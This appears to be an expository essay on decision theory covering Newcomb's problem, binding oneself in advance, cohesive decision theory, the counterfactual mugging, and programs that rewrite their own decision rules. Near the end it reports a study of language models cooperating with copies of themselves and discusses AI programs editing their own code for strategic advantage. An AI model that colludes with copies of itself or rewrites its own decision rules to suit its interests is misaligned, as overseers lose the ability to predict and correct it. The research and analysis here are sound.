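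If the demon is also right 99 percent of the time, someone with a two-boxing disposition can expect 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, and someone with a one-boxing disposition $11,000. Here the pill would cost Daniel $980,000, almost exactly what it gains him in Newcomb's problem. If he had to decide before learning which game he would face, the pill would be worth taking only if he thought Newcomb's problem was at least slightly more likely than the Revenge. Schwarz concludes that unless we know more about the world, we can't say which disposition is better.

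He considers the two games equally fair, but they differ in one respect that matters to Yudkowsky. In the Revenge, rich and poor players make the same choice, so the poor can't follow Yudkowsky's advice to do the act they envy. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer could do what the rich do. But according to CDT, taking one box after the scan would just lose her $1,000, so this difference won't persuade anyone who isn't already inclined to take one box.

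One of Schwarz's readers objected that the two games aren't equally common. Vengeful demons are rare, but people constantly judge one another's character to decide whom to trust, and someone who really is trustworthy gains far more from this than she loses by passing up chances to cheat. Maria's honesty was worth 8,000 dollars a year to her for the same reason, and it is a good reason to have such a disposition. Schwarz answered that Newcomb-like problems may be common only if we assume that people care about nothing but money or pleasure. Real people also care about one another, their integrity and their reputation. When they keep their word for these reasons, CDT may already tell them to keep it.

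Greene could accept the Revenge without giving up his approach. He suspects that no theory does best in every suitable case, and he claims only that an act is rational if the theory that does best in the case at hand recommends it. But what counts as rational then depends heavily on which cases we group together. If Daniel will face only Newcomb's problem, a one-boxing theory does best. If he might face either game, which theory does best depends on how likely each game is, and it seems strange that he would have to find this out when he is standing in front of the boxes.

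### Playing against a perfect copy

Some one-boxers rely on an argument that doesn't involve pills. Suppose Daniel is a deterministic computer program, and a perfect copy of him is running far away with the same inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for himself, and each cares only about his own money. Daniel can't causally affect what his copy does, so under CDT he should take the $1,000. The copy does the same, and they get $1,000 each. If Daniel had sent the million, his copy would have sent one too.

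One-boxers can add that CDT has Daniel compare amounts he has no reason to expect. If he starts out 99 percent sure that his copy will take the $1,000, CDT values sending the million at $10,000 and taking the $1,000 at $11,000. But he knows that he and his copy will do the same thing, so he will get either $1,000,000 or $1,000.

This argument is equally good before and after the copying, so it gives Daniel a reason to cooperate now, not just a reason to have made himself cooperative earlier. If the same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem, he has no reason to try to lose his one-boxing disposition on Tuesday, and the conflict between the two days disappears.

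It isn't obvious that it applies. A perfect copy can't choose differently from Daniel, but a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time is sometimes wrong, so Daniel could take one box and find it empty. One-boxers think a strong correlation is enough, but a causal decision theorist can reply that this just assumes EDT again. Even the case of the copy is open to dispute. If the program is bound to take the $1,000, it can't send the million, and people disagree about what would follow if it did.

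### Deciding before the scan

Wolfgang Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but he came to think that rational people shouldn't complain that the predictor rewards irrationality. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box and can do so without treating mere evidence as a reason to act.

Spohn represents decision problems as graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, Daniel's act and the prediction each have an arrow to the money he gets, but no arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so Daniel should take both boxes. Spohn thinks this graph leaves out the decision itself. By a decision he means the whole state of mind, including beliefs and desires, that ends in an intention and causes the act. He calls the graph with the decision added *reflexive* because the agent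 now thinks about his own decision as well as his options.

Whether adding the decision to the graph favors one-boxing depends on what causes the prediction. The philosopher Ellery Eells had already drawn a graph in which some unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision. But once Daniel knows what he is deciding, he learns nothing more about that factor from his act, so he should still take both boxes. Spohn proposes instead that the decision causes both the act and the prediction. By deciding on one box, Daniel then makes it likely that the box is full, and all the arrows still run forward in time.

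Spohn explains the difference with an example about smoking. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Someone who wants to smoke should do so, because abstaining won't change her genes. Now suppose the desire itself causes cancer, though smoking still doesn't. It would then be better not to have the desire, and a rational person would neither have it nor smoke. On Spohn's view, the decision to take both boxes is like the desire in the second case, since it does its harm before Daniel touches the boxes.

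This works only if Daniel decides before the scan. He can do that if he hears about the game on Monday, but in the standard story he first hears about it when he is standing in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that he may then discover that he was committed to one box all along. People can believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it, and perhaps they can be committed to a choice in the same way. Spohn admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. The suggestion also offers little help to someone who discovers on Tuesday that he is disposed to take both boxes.

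Spohn's account explains why Daniel can't carry out a plan to commit to one box and then take both. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider. An observer may see a woman sincerely decide to marry a man and, two weeks later, just as sincerely decide not to. But she can't foresee the second decision while making the first, because if she did, she would not yet have decided. So if Daniel expects on Monday to decide again on Tuesday, he hasn't yet decided.

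Spohn says less about how to become decided in this sense. If Daniel starts thinking again in front of the boxes, the right graph is one in which he decides after the scan, and there he should take both. Spohn can say that Daniel was then never really decided, but this won't help Daniel on Monday if he is trying to make sure that he is. Schwarz takes Spohn to be recommending that people bind themselves to one-boxing in advance, but the toxin puzzle put in doubt whether they can do this simply by deciding. In his talk *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn says that we can't simply decide to will what we will, or choose our desires as we choose meals from a menu. Since a decision in his sense includes desires, Daniel has less control over it than over whether he swallows a pill.

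Some theorists think a theory of choice should leave out the agent's beliefs about his own choice. *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, an online essay, cites the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who prefers models in which agents have no beliefs about a choice while making it. Spohn has long argued that an agent needs no probabilities for the acts he is now considering, since they play no part in working out which act is best. He still holds this, but he lets agents predict their later decisions and the acts that will follow from them. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn with a different kind of causal model, which also supports one-boxing and is meant to stay closer to Nozick's story.

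Spohn (2025), in *Reflective choice*, has since proposed a rule for agents who foresee changes in their own beliefs or preferences. He argues that they need a view about which changes would be for the better, and that the usual methods of planning ahead don't provide one. We can apply this to Daniel, who foresees on Monday that by Tuesday he will know the scan is over and will want to take both boxes. On Monday he has good reason to hope he won't want this. But his aims will be the same on Tuesday and his new belief will be true, so it is hard for him to dismiss that later desire as a mistake.

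## Binding oneself in advance: Ulysses and Satan's apple

Ulysses, the hero of Homer's *Odyssey*, has a better reason than Daniel to distrust his later self. He is sailing home past the island of the Sirens, whose song makes everyone who hears it want to stay there. Ulysses would like to hear the song and then go home. But he knows the song will change what he wants, and that he will then steer for the island whatever he resolves now. He can't lose this disposition at will, so he makes sure he can't act on it. He has his crew stop their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go.

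### Three ways of choosing over time

Suppose that, by Ulysses' present standards, hearing the song and sailing home untied is worth 100. Sailing home tied to the mast is uncomfortable and humiliating, so it is worth 90, and staying on the island is worth 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes three approaches to a series of choices like this.

A *myopic* or naive chooser assumes he can follow any path he likes, and takes the one that now looks best. A myopic Ulysses aims for 100, sails untied, hears the song and gets 0. A *sophisticated* chooser works backward from the last choice. He predicts what he will want then, and considers only the outcomes he can expect to reach. A sophisticated Ulysses sees that sailing untied will get him 0, so he chooses the ropes and gets 90. A *resolute* chooser picks the best plan at the outset and carries it out because he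 adopted it. If Ulysses could do this, he would get 100. But the encyclopedia notes that resolute choice is not meant for someone whose attitudes change as his do.

The sailors who died on the island before Ulysses may not have been myopic in quite this sense. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, supposes they thought they were choosing between a short route and a detour, and didn't know the short route led to a further choice. A sailor who knew only about the song would take the detour and arrive late. Ulysses does better because the sorceress Circe tells him about the wax and then about the mast. With wax in his own ears too, he could sail safely past the island without ropes, but he would miss the song. Tied to the mast, he can hear it and still get home. Economists have usually treated the story as an example of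 changing tastes, but Hammond uses it to show how a decision tree can grow as people learn of new options.

### When binding costs something

The ropes leave Ulysses 10 worse off, but they are the best he can do. Frank, the farmer who wanted Nell's help with his harvest, may be able to avoid such a loss, because his preferences stay the same throughout. Let harvesting alone be worth 20 to him, exchanging help 40, and getting help without returning it 60. (These are the earlier figures multiplied by 60.) Suppose that, for a fee worth 10, a notary will draw up a bond under which Frank would forfeit far more than a week's work if he failed to help Nell. Nell can predict perfectly what he will do.

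```
Frank talks to Nell
|
+-- he buys the bond; Nell helps; he helps ............ 30
|
+-- he only gives his word
    |
    +-- Nell foresees that he won't help, and
    |   doesn't help him .............................. 20
    |
    +-- Nell foresees that he will help, and helps him
        |
        +-- he helps her .............................. 40
        +-- he stays at home .......................... 60
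```

A myopic Frank aims for 60, so he gives his word while planning to stay at home. Nell sees this, and he gets 20. A sophisticated Frank knows that after getting her help he would prefer 60 to 40, and that she knows it too, so he buys the bond and gets 30. A resolute Frank gives his word, keeps it and gets 40. He is better off than the sophisticated Frank by exactly the notary's fee. Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Reason and Preference*, object that outside enforcement works but uses up resources to make people do what is in their own interest anyway.

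However, when Nell's crops are ready, Frank is choosing between helping her, worth 40 to him, and staying at home, worth 60, and the fee no longer matters. He needs a reason to help her then, as well as a reason to have planned to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that choosing against one's preferences to carry out an old plan seems to defy the notion of preference. If Frank cares about keeping to his plans, the values of the outcomes should already reflect that. Staying at home would then be worth less than 40 to him, and a sophisticated Frank would help Nell without a bond. If instead Frank is no longer free to stay at home, the decision tree shows a choice he doesn't have.

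McClennen (1988) answers in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that a resolute agent never acts against the preferences for actions he has when he chooses. The action Frank prefers can depend on the plan he is carrying out, and a resolute Frank prefers to help, even though he prefers the outcome worth 60 when he considers the outcomes separately from how he came to face them. McClennen therefore thinks it may be misleading to call him a constrained maximizer, since he isn't holding himself back. He doesn't need unusual willpower either. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen regards weakness of will as a sign of imperfect rationality.

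This is close to MacIntosh's proposal that Frank should come to want to help, except that Frank still ranks the outcomes as he did before. It answers the charge that he acts against his preferences, but it doesn't explain why his preferences for actions should follow his plan. McClennen argues that preferences that vary with context are sometimes useful and hence rational, though he acknowledges that most writers disagree. Sobel would reject the step from useful to rational, and MacIntosh could add that the preference stops being useful once Nell has helped.

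### An apple in infinitely many pieces

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes an agent who, unlike Frank with his bond, has no way to bind herself. She is ruined as a result, although nobody is trying to predict her and her preferences never change.

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She likes apple, but God will expel her from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, adds numbers. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. Eve values each piece at its fraction of the apple, and expulsion at −10. Satan offers the second piece 30 seconds after the first, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so within a minute he has offered them all.

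If Eve could decide about all the pieces at once, she would be safe. Satan might argue that she should take them all, because each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others. Arntzenius and his coauthors reply that this inference works only in finite cases. Suppose you are choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, and your green pants go better than any other pants with whatever else you wear. At least one outfit is best, and it must include the green pants, since otherwise you could improve it by changing into them. But Eve has no best option. Taking a million pieces is better than taking a thousand, taking a million and one is better still, and taking all of them is a disaster. She should choose some large finite number.

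But Satan offers the pieces one at a time. Consider Eve's position when he offers her piece $n$. She is sure that her choice now won't influence her later choices. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, she can add this one and stay in the Garden, and she gains $1/2^n$. If she takes infinitely many of the others, God will expel her whatever she does about this one, so she may as well have it, and again she gains $1/2^n$. Either way she does better by taking it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with

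$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^n} - 10 = 1 - 10 = -9$$

She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and almost 1 if she had stopped after a hundred. She can work this out before the first offer, but knowing it doesn't save her. Suppose she plans to take a million pieces and then stop. When Satan offers the next one, she is free to change her mind, and taking one more piece is still better than refusing it.

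Eve takes all the offers into account, and the argument for taking the next piece still holds. A man in another of the puzzles makes the mistake of judging each offer as if it were the only one. He accepts infinitely many offers of ten numbered roubles, each on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he has. He gains nine roubles each time but ends up with none, because he burns every rouble at some point.

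It depends on her belief that her choices don't influence one another. If she thought that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. Binding herself would also save her, but only if the binding were extremely reliable, whereas Ulysses would do very well with ropes that held 99 times in 100. Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and his coauthors that if, after binding herself, she still had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, then over infinitely many offers she would take infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

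### The defense of agents who cannot bind themselves

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is rationally required to get herself expelled. They reject the suggestion that her whole sequence of choices is irrational even though each choice is rational. People face decisions one at a time, they think, so if every choice is rational, decision theory gives no grounds for criticizing her.

To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and his coauthors replace Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles. Each advisor decides about one piece, and all of them care only about Eve. Advisor 37 knows he can't influence the others, so he should advise taking piece 37, and every other advisor should do the same for his. Together the advisors ruin her, but it is hard to say which of them made a mistake. Under evidential decision theory, an advisor who thinks the others are like him could treat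 his own refusal as evidence that they are refusing too. But Arntzenius and his coauthors are causal decision theorists, so they don't count this as a reason to refuse.

They conclude that rational people should welcome any ability to bind themselves. Those who lack it may be punished, "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Meacham generalizes this into what he calls the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The three philosophers confirmed to him that this was their position.

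The same kind of defense matters outside infinite cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* defines a dynamic choice problem as one in which a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly, although each choice seems to serve them well. Its examples include self-destructive addiction and environmental damage. Infinity makes Eve's case unusually clean. According to *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, agents like her can lose money as surely as people with circular preferences, though their preferences have no obvious defect.

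Schwarz gives a finite example in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. Daniel plays a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected him to take it alone. Afterwards he has to bet on whether her prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. He trusts the predictor, so he will bet that she was right. Knowing this, and confident that she expected him to take one box, he takes one box and wins the bet, for a total of $125. Taking both boxes and betting that she was wrong would have paid $175. If she had instead expected him to take both, he would have lost $75 with his actual choices and only $25 with the alternative pair. The alternative therefore leaves him $50 better off whatever she predicted, and Daniel knows this from the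 start.

Schwarz does not think this counts against causal decision theory. At each point Daniel controls only his present choice, and he should treat his later choices like someone else's. When two people defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, both would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. This supports the advisors analogy. It fits one person less well, since Eve can remember her plan and is herself the one who abandons it.

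### Meacham's objection

Meacham first distinguishes two senses in which an agent might be able to bind herself. She might have extra options, each of which takes her straight to the outcome of some plan, or she might have the willpower to carry out whatever she plans. Being tied to the mast is an extra option. Meacham argues that Arntzenius and his coauthors must mean extra options, because willpower would not help an agent who follows standard decision theory. If Eve planned to stop after a hundred pieces and did so, she would violate the theory by refusing the next piece.

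He then applies the principle to three other debates, including one about whether evidential decision theorists get richer than causal ones. A causal decision theorist can reply that both theories sometimes make people poor. Arntzenius later devised such a case, in which the Yankees play ten baseball games against the Red Sox and have a 90 percent chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 if correct and loses $2 if not, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 if correct and loses $1 if not. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win or lose.

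A causal decision theorist ignores the announcement and bets on the Yankees, with an expected gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 a game. An evidential decision theorist always bets on the Red Sox, because she would rather win $2 than $1 if she hears that she will win, and would rather lose $1 than $2 if she hears that she will lose. Over ten games, the causal decision theorist can expect to gain $7 and the evidential decision theorist can expect to lose $7.

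But if the evidential decision theorist could bind herself beforehand, she would bind herself to betting on the Yankees. She loses only because she can't do so, and under the Binding Principle such losses don't count against her theory. The causal decision theorist can't use this defense in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made her prediction before he was born, because he could never have bound himself early enough to affect it. So the principle, which causal decision theorists proposed, helps evidential decision theorists.

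The principle also helps causal decision theory in a case by Reed Richter. A man believes that Death has predicted whether he will go to Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him there. He is halfway between the two cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left before nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. Each time he walks toward one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there and turns back. He wanders the desert for four hours, tired and thirsty, and then goes to whichever city is closer. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk straight there, so by the principle, the wasted hours do not count against the theory.

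The remaining debate is about whether a decision rule should recommend itself. Suppose we rank whole strategies by the standard a rule uses for single acts. The rule recommends itself if the strategy of someone who follows it ranks among the best. Causal decision theory fails this test in Satan's apple, because Eve's strategy of taking every slice has one of the worst results. It passes if we consider only agents who can bind themselves, since they would choose a good strategy at the start. Evidential decision theory also fails in some cases and passes with the same restriction.

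Meacham rejects the principle that has all these effects. He argues that giving Eve the option of binding herself creates a different decision problem, and that her doing well in that problem doesn't answer the complaint that a theory ruins her in the one she actually faces. He compares the principle to defending causal decision theory by saying that the man in the desert would have no trouble if he could choose his city with a coin that Death couldn't predict. Such a coin would change his situation considerably, raising his chance of survival from almost nothing to one half. People would benefit from having one, but they would also benefit from being omniscient, and nobody thinks a theory may therefore give bad advice to people who aren't.

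Schwarz finds this comparison less damaging, because he has argued elsewhere that ideally rational agents need the ability to randomize. He is also somewhat sympathetic to the idea that they need the ability to bind themselves. But Arntzenius and his coauthors deny that lacking this ability is a deficiency in rationality. If it were, Eve would not be fully rational when she takes the last of the apple, and they could no longer use her as an example of a rational agent who comes to ruin.

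Meacham allows that a weaker principle is plausible, on which a decision rule can't be faulted for a bad result that no rule could avoid without binding. This would excuse standard decision theory only if every other rule also led Eve to a bad result, so he describes one that doesn't.

### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Under what Meacham calls cohesive decision theory, an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. A *comprehensive strategy* assigns an act to every decision problem that she might face. The agent evaluates such strategies with her initial credences, or degrees of belief, and her initial utilities:

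$$CoEU(CS) = \sum_i ic(w_i : CS)\; iu(w_i)$$

Here $CS$ is the proposition that she follows the strategy, the $w_i$ are the ways the world might be, $iu$ gives her initial utilities, and $ic(w_i : CS)$ is her initial credence in $w_i$ on the supposition that she follows the strategy. One can read this supposition causally or evidentially, so there are two versions of the theory. She then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present situation.

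The theory resembles resolute choice, but the agent doesn't need willpower, foresight or a plan made in advance. She also uses what she has learned. Her initial credences determine which strategy is best, but that strategy can assign her different acts depending on what she now believes.

In Eve's case, taking the first hundred pieces is worth almost 1 and taking every piece is worth −9. No strategy is best, so Meacham allows her to follow any that comes extremely close to 1. She may therefore stop at some point, but at every point another good strategy has her take the next piece and stop later. If she may follow any of them at each step, she could permissibly keep taking pieces until she had taken them all. Meacham acknowledges that the theory only permits her to stop, whereas a view like McClennen's requires her to stop if she has planned to. So an agent without a plan is no longer required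 to ruin herself, but she is still allowed to.

Ulysses raises a more serious problem for cohesive decision theory. By his initial standards, the best strategy is to sail untied, hear the song and go home, which is worth 100. The theory therefore implies that he should refuse the ropes, even though he won't follow the rest of the strategy and will end up on the island. Meacham accepts a similar result for an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go. For someone who will carry out the whole strategy, following the theory is like being resolute. But if Ulysses follows it when he refuses the ropes and then abandons it at the island, he does exactly what the myopic Ulysses does.

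It also matters which credences count as initial. Meacham thinks using the first credences a person ever had would be arbitrary, and prefers those she ought to have if she had no evidence. Initial utilities seem just as arbitrary, since hardly anyone thinks adults should act on what they wanted as infants. He offers a second version of the theory that uses the agent's present utilities and averages over what she thinks her initial credences might have been.

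### The counterfactual mugging

Eve is better off refusing the million-and-first piece and all the later ones than taking them all. In a puzzle called the counterfactual mugging, an agent who follows the best strategy can end up worse off than if he had ignored it, with no chance of getting anything back.

A woman who predicts people's choices almost perfectly, and never lies, tells Oscar that she has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, so she is asking him for $100. If it had come up heads, she would have given him $10,000, provided she had predicted that he would pay after tails. Oscar had never heard of the game before and will never play it again.

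Under both causal and evidential decision theory, he should refuse. He knows that the coin came up tails, so paying can't cause him to receive $10,000, and it isn't evidence that he will. It just costs him $100. But before the toss, he would have seen things differently. If we treat the predictions as perfect, count a dollar as one unit of utility and use the evidential version of Meacham's theory, the two strategies are worth

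$$CoEU(\text{pay after tails}) = 0.5 \times 10{,}000 + 0.5 \times (-100) = 4{,}950$$

$$CoEU(\text{refuse after tails}) = 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0$$

So under cohesive decision theory Oscar should pay, even if the woman's predictions are imperfect. If she is right with probability $p$ about what people would do, paying is the better strategy whenever $p$ is above 0.505. Under the causal version, he should pay only if his strategy could affect her prediction, so he should refuse if she made it before he was born.

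If Oscar had heard about the game before the toss, causal and evidential decision theorists could agree that he should bind himself to paying, at any cost below $4,950. They would also agree that, after tails, he should get out of the commitment if he can. Cohesive decision theorists think he should pay even if he never bound himself and is free to walk away. On their view, the disposition to pay is worth having before the toss, and he has no reason to drop it afterward.

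Many people will ask why Oscar should act on his old credence that heads was as likely as tails, now that he knows the coin came up tails. Meacham replies that this complaint assumes what is in dispute if it takes "reasonable" to mean maximizing expected utility by one's present credences. He thinks we are justified in accepting a version of the theory to the extent that it gives the intuitively correct answers. This is a fair reply for Eve, since almost everyone thinks she should stop. It is less helpful for Oscar, because paying $100 for nothing seems to many people to be the wrong answer. Eve's restraint keeps her in the Garden, whereas Oscar's willingness to pay would have profited him only if the coin had come up heads.

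The theory also makes Oscar's choice depend on games he isn't playing. Schwarz says that it, like functional decision theory, is open to his objection from Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon rewards the opposite disposition. A second woman might toss a coin and, after heads, give $10,000 to anyone she predicts would *refuse* to pay the first. Meeting her is worth $5,000 on average to a refuser and nothing to a payer. If the initial probability of meeting the first woman is $m$ and that of meeting the second is $m'$, paying is the better strategy only if $4{,}950\,m > 5{,}000\,m'$, that is, if $m'$ is less than 99 percent of $m$. Knowing which woman he has met doesn't change Oscar's calculation, which uses his initial credences. He would have to know how common the two kinds of stranger seemed before he had any evidence, and it is hard to see how he could.

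Some people try to reconcile the two sides by saying that they answer different questions. Paying is the best *policy* and refusing is the best *act*, much as Parfit thought it rational for Ruth to become a threat-ignorer but irrational for her to ignore the threat. The online essay *coherent care* attributes this view to Daniel Herrmann and finds a similar one in Will MacAskill's criticism of functional decision theory. The essay concerns updateless decision theory, which, like Meacham's theory, evaluates policies from a standpoint before the evidence arrived, and it argues against the reconciliation. One difficulty is that Oscar has to either hand over the money or keep it, and knowing that each answer is correct for its own question doesn't help him decide which question to ask.

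*Reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* also proposes keeping the recommendations of such theories but no longer treating them as part of decision theory. Oscar would pay because he values something like cooperating with his past self. This makes paying easier to understand, since people do keep resolutions out of a kind of loyalty. But if Oscar cares about this, it should count in the value of the outcomes, and if it is worth more than $100 to him, he should pay under causal decision theory too. The loyalty is also strange when he first hears of the game after losing the toss, because his past self never asked him to pay and he can only go along with what it would have asked.

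## A program that can rewrite its own decision rule

A computer program that can edit its own code can easily lose a disposition at will, which seemed strange in Maria's case. Ulysses needed ropes, Walter needed a drug, and Helen could not make herself intend to drink the toxin, but the program only has to change its code. If one of its lines makes it take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, it can delete the line and write another. We can then ask which edits each decision theory recommends.

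Programs are also easier to read than people, and close to transparent, because anyone with a copy of the code can run it and see what it does. But if a program has rewritten its decision rule since the copy was made, the copy may no longer show what the program will do.

### What a causal program would turn itself into

Suppose a program that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can rewrite itself at noon on Monday. On Tuesday it will play two Newcomb games, each with the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000 and its own predictor, who is right 99 percent of the time. The first predictor copied the program's code at nine on Monday morning and filled her boxes before noon. The second will copy the code at three on Monday afternoon.

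Under CDT, the program compares possible successors by what adopting each would cause. Nothing it writes at noon can affect the first predictor's opaque box, which is full with some fixed probability $f$. But the rewrite affects the second predictor's box, because she will read the new code.

| Successor | First game | Second game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box in both | $1{,}000{,}000f$ | 990,000 | $1{,}000{,}000f$ + 990,000 |
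| Both boxes in both | $1{,}000{,}000f$ + 1,000 | 11,000 | $1{,}000{,}000f$ + 12,000 |
| Both boxes in the first, one in the second | $1{,}000{,}000f$ + 1,000 | 990,000 | $1{,}000{,}000f$ + 991,000 |

The third successor is best whatever $f$ is, so the program turns itself into that. Its usual name is Son-of-CDT.

The first predictor could work out from the old code that the program would rewrite itself at noon and what its successor would do in her game, so she has very probably left her box empty. Son-of-CDT's expected winnings are $11,000 from the first game and $990,000 from the second, for a total of $1,001,000. The expected total for a program that had been a one-boxer since before nine o'clock is $1,980,000. The CDT program can calculate this too, but by noon nothing it does can cause it to have been a one-boxer before nine.

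*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes the successor more generally. If a CDT program rewrites itself at time $t$, its successor will do whatever would have been best according to the causal relations as they stood at $t$. It will do well in all Newcomb-like problems that begin after $t$ and badly in those that began earlier.

This description assumes that later predictors reward only what the program does in their own games. If the second predictor also paid a large bonus to programs that would take one box in the first game, the program would do better to write one-boxing in that game into its successor too. So the best successor depends on who will read the code and what they reward, much as the value of Daniel's pill depended on whether he would face Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge.

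According to *Reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, the date on which people commit themselves hardly matters, because nobody was predicting them closely enough before then. The date matters more for a program, because somebody may have kept its first version and could use it to predict what the program will do.

### Meeting a copy

Soares and Fallenstein also apply this to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one program. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The program can rewrite itself at time 1, somebody copies it at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and the copies play at time 4.

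At time 1, a CDT program calculates that if it makes itself cooperative, both copies will be cooperative and it will get 2 instead of 1, so it rewrites itself. If it fails to do so at time 1, then at time 3 it treats the other copy's choice as fixed, just as Daniel would have under CDT, so it keeps its rule and defects. The other copy does the same, and each gets 1.

Soares and Fallenstein accept that a programmer who can edit just one copy, after the copying, should make it defect, because her edit won't appear in the other one. They think a program at time 3 is in a different position, since its copy will reach the same conclusion about whether to rewrite itself. A causal decision theorist will answer that each copy still controls only its own code, just as the programmer controls only the copy she edits. This is the disagreement about Newcomb's problem applied to the choice of which code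 to write.

A program that already cooperates with its copies doesn't need to rewrite its decision rule, so its starting rule matters. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how nine language models behave in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when they know how similar they are to the other player. They gave each model a similarity score between 0 and 100 percent and collected ten decisions at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at a score of 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

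The models that cooperated mostly cited their own payoff as the reason, and seldom concern for the other player. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding, from its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models view evidential decision theory (EDT) more favorably. But some models responded just as readily to scores that were only random noise, so their cooperation may not depend on any real connection between the players. The experiments tested only choices within a game and gave no model the chance to rewrite its own decision rule, so we don't know whether a model that cooperates with its twin would keep the disposition to do so.

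### Blackmail with an old copy of the code

A CDT program may also refuse an edit that would have protected it. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a case they call Retro Blackmail. A program has made a fortune on the stock market. An honest researcher who can perfectly predict any program from its code obtains this program's original code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program sends him $100 million within a day. He hates risk, so he will release the virus only if he is confident that the program will pay. The program can rewrite itself after he obtains the code but before he decides, and both of them know all of this.

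If the attacker had not yet taken the code, the program could make itself refuse all such demands, and he would read this in the code and leave it alone. But once he has the code, a CDT program reasons about the copy he is studying as if it were a different agent. If that copy would make itself refuse, he won't attack, so the program doesn't need to do the same. If the copy wouldn't, he will attack, and then it is better to be able to pay $100 million than to lose $150 million. The program therefore concludes that rewriting itself can't help and might do harm.

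The program therefore leaves itself able to pay. Its copy would do the same, and the researcher sees this, so he collects his $100 million. The program would even pay to avoid the patch. If it believes with probability $r$ that the copy would stay unpatched, it expects being patched to cost it $50r$ million dollars. When $r$ is 1, it would pay $49 million to remain open to blackmail.

Ruth escaped from Carl by the same kind of change, but Carl could see that she had changed, whereas the researcher looks only at an earlier version of the program. If he checked the current code before releasing the virus, the patch would affect his decision, and CDT would recommend it. The program could try to send him the new version, but he has good reason to announce that he won't open it.

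### The argument from stability

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) calls a decision rule reflectively inconsistent if an agent who follows it wishes she had a different one. CDT is inconsistent in this sense, since the program that expected a Newcomb game on Tuesday ranked another rule above its own. Yudkowsky argues that this is a defect. If a rule recommends following a different rule, that seems to be evidence against it.

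EDT has the same trouble in a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. Each subject drinks one of two sodas, assigned at random. One gives people an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns them $1,000,000 after the study, and the other gives them a desire for vanilla and earns them nothing. Then they choose an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. Of those who chose each flavor, 90% had drunk the matching soda. At the moment of choice, EDT values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, because choosing chocolate is evidence of having drunk the $1,000,000 soda. But committing to a flavor before drinking gives no evidence about which soda one will get. Committing to vanilla is then worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000, so a program that followed EDT would rewrite itself to eat vanilla.

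One reply is that a suitable reward could give an agent reason to replace almost any decision rule, as with Parfit's demon. Yudkowsky accepts this and gives his own example. A superintelligence offers a mother $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B, but will kill her daughter unless she chooses alphabetically, without considering the consequences. If she could rewrite her decision rule, she obviously should, and this is no criticism of her original rule.

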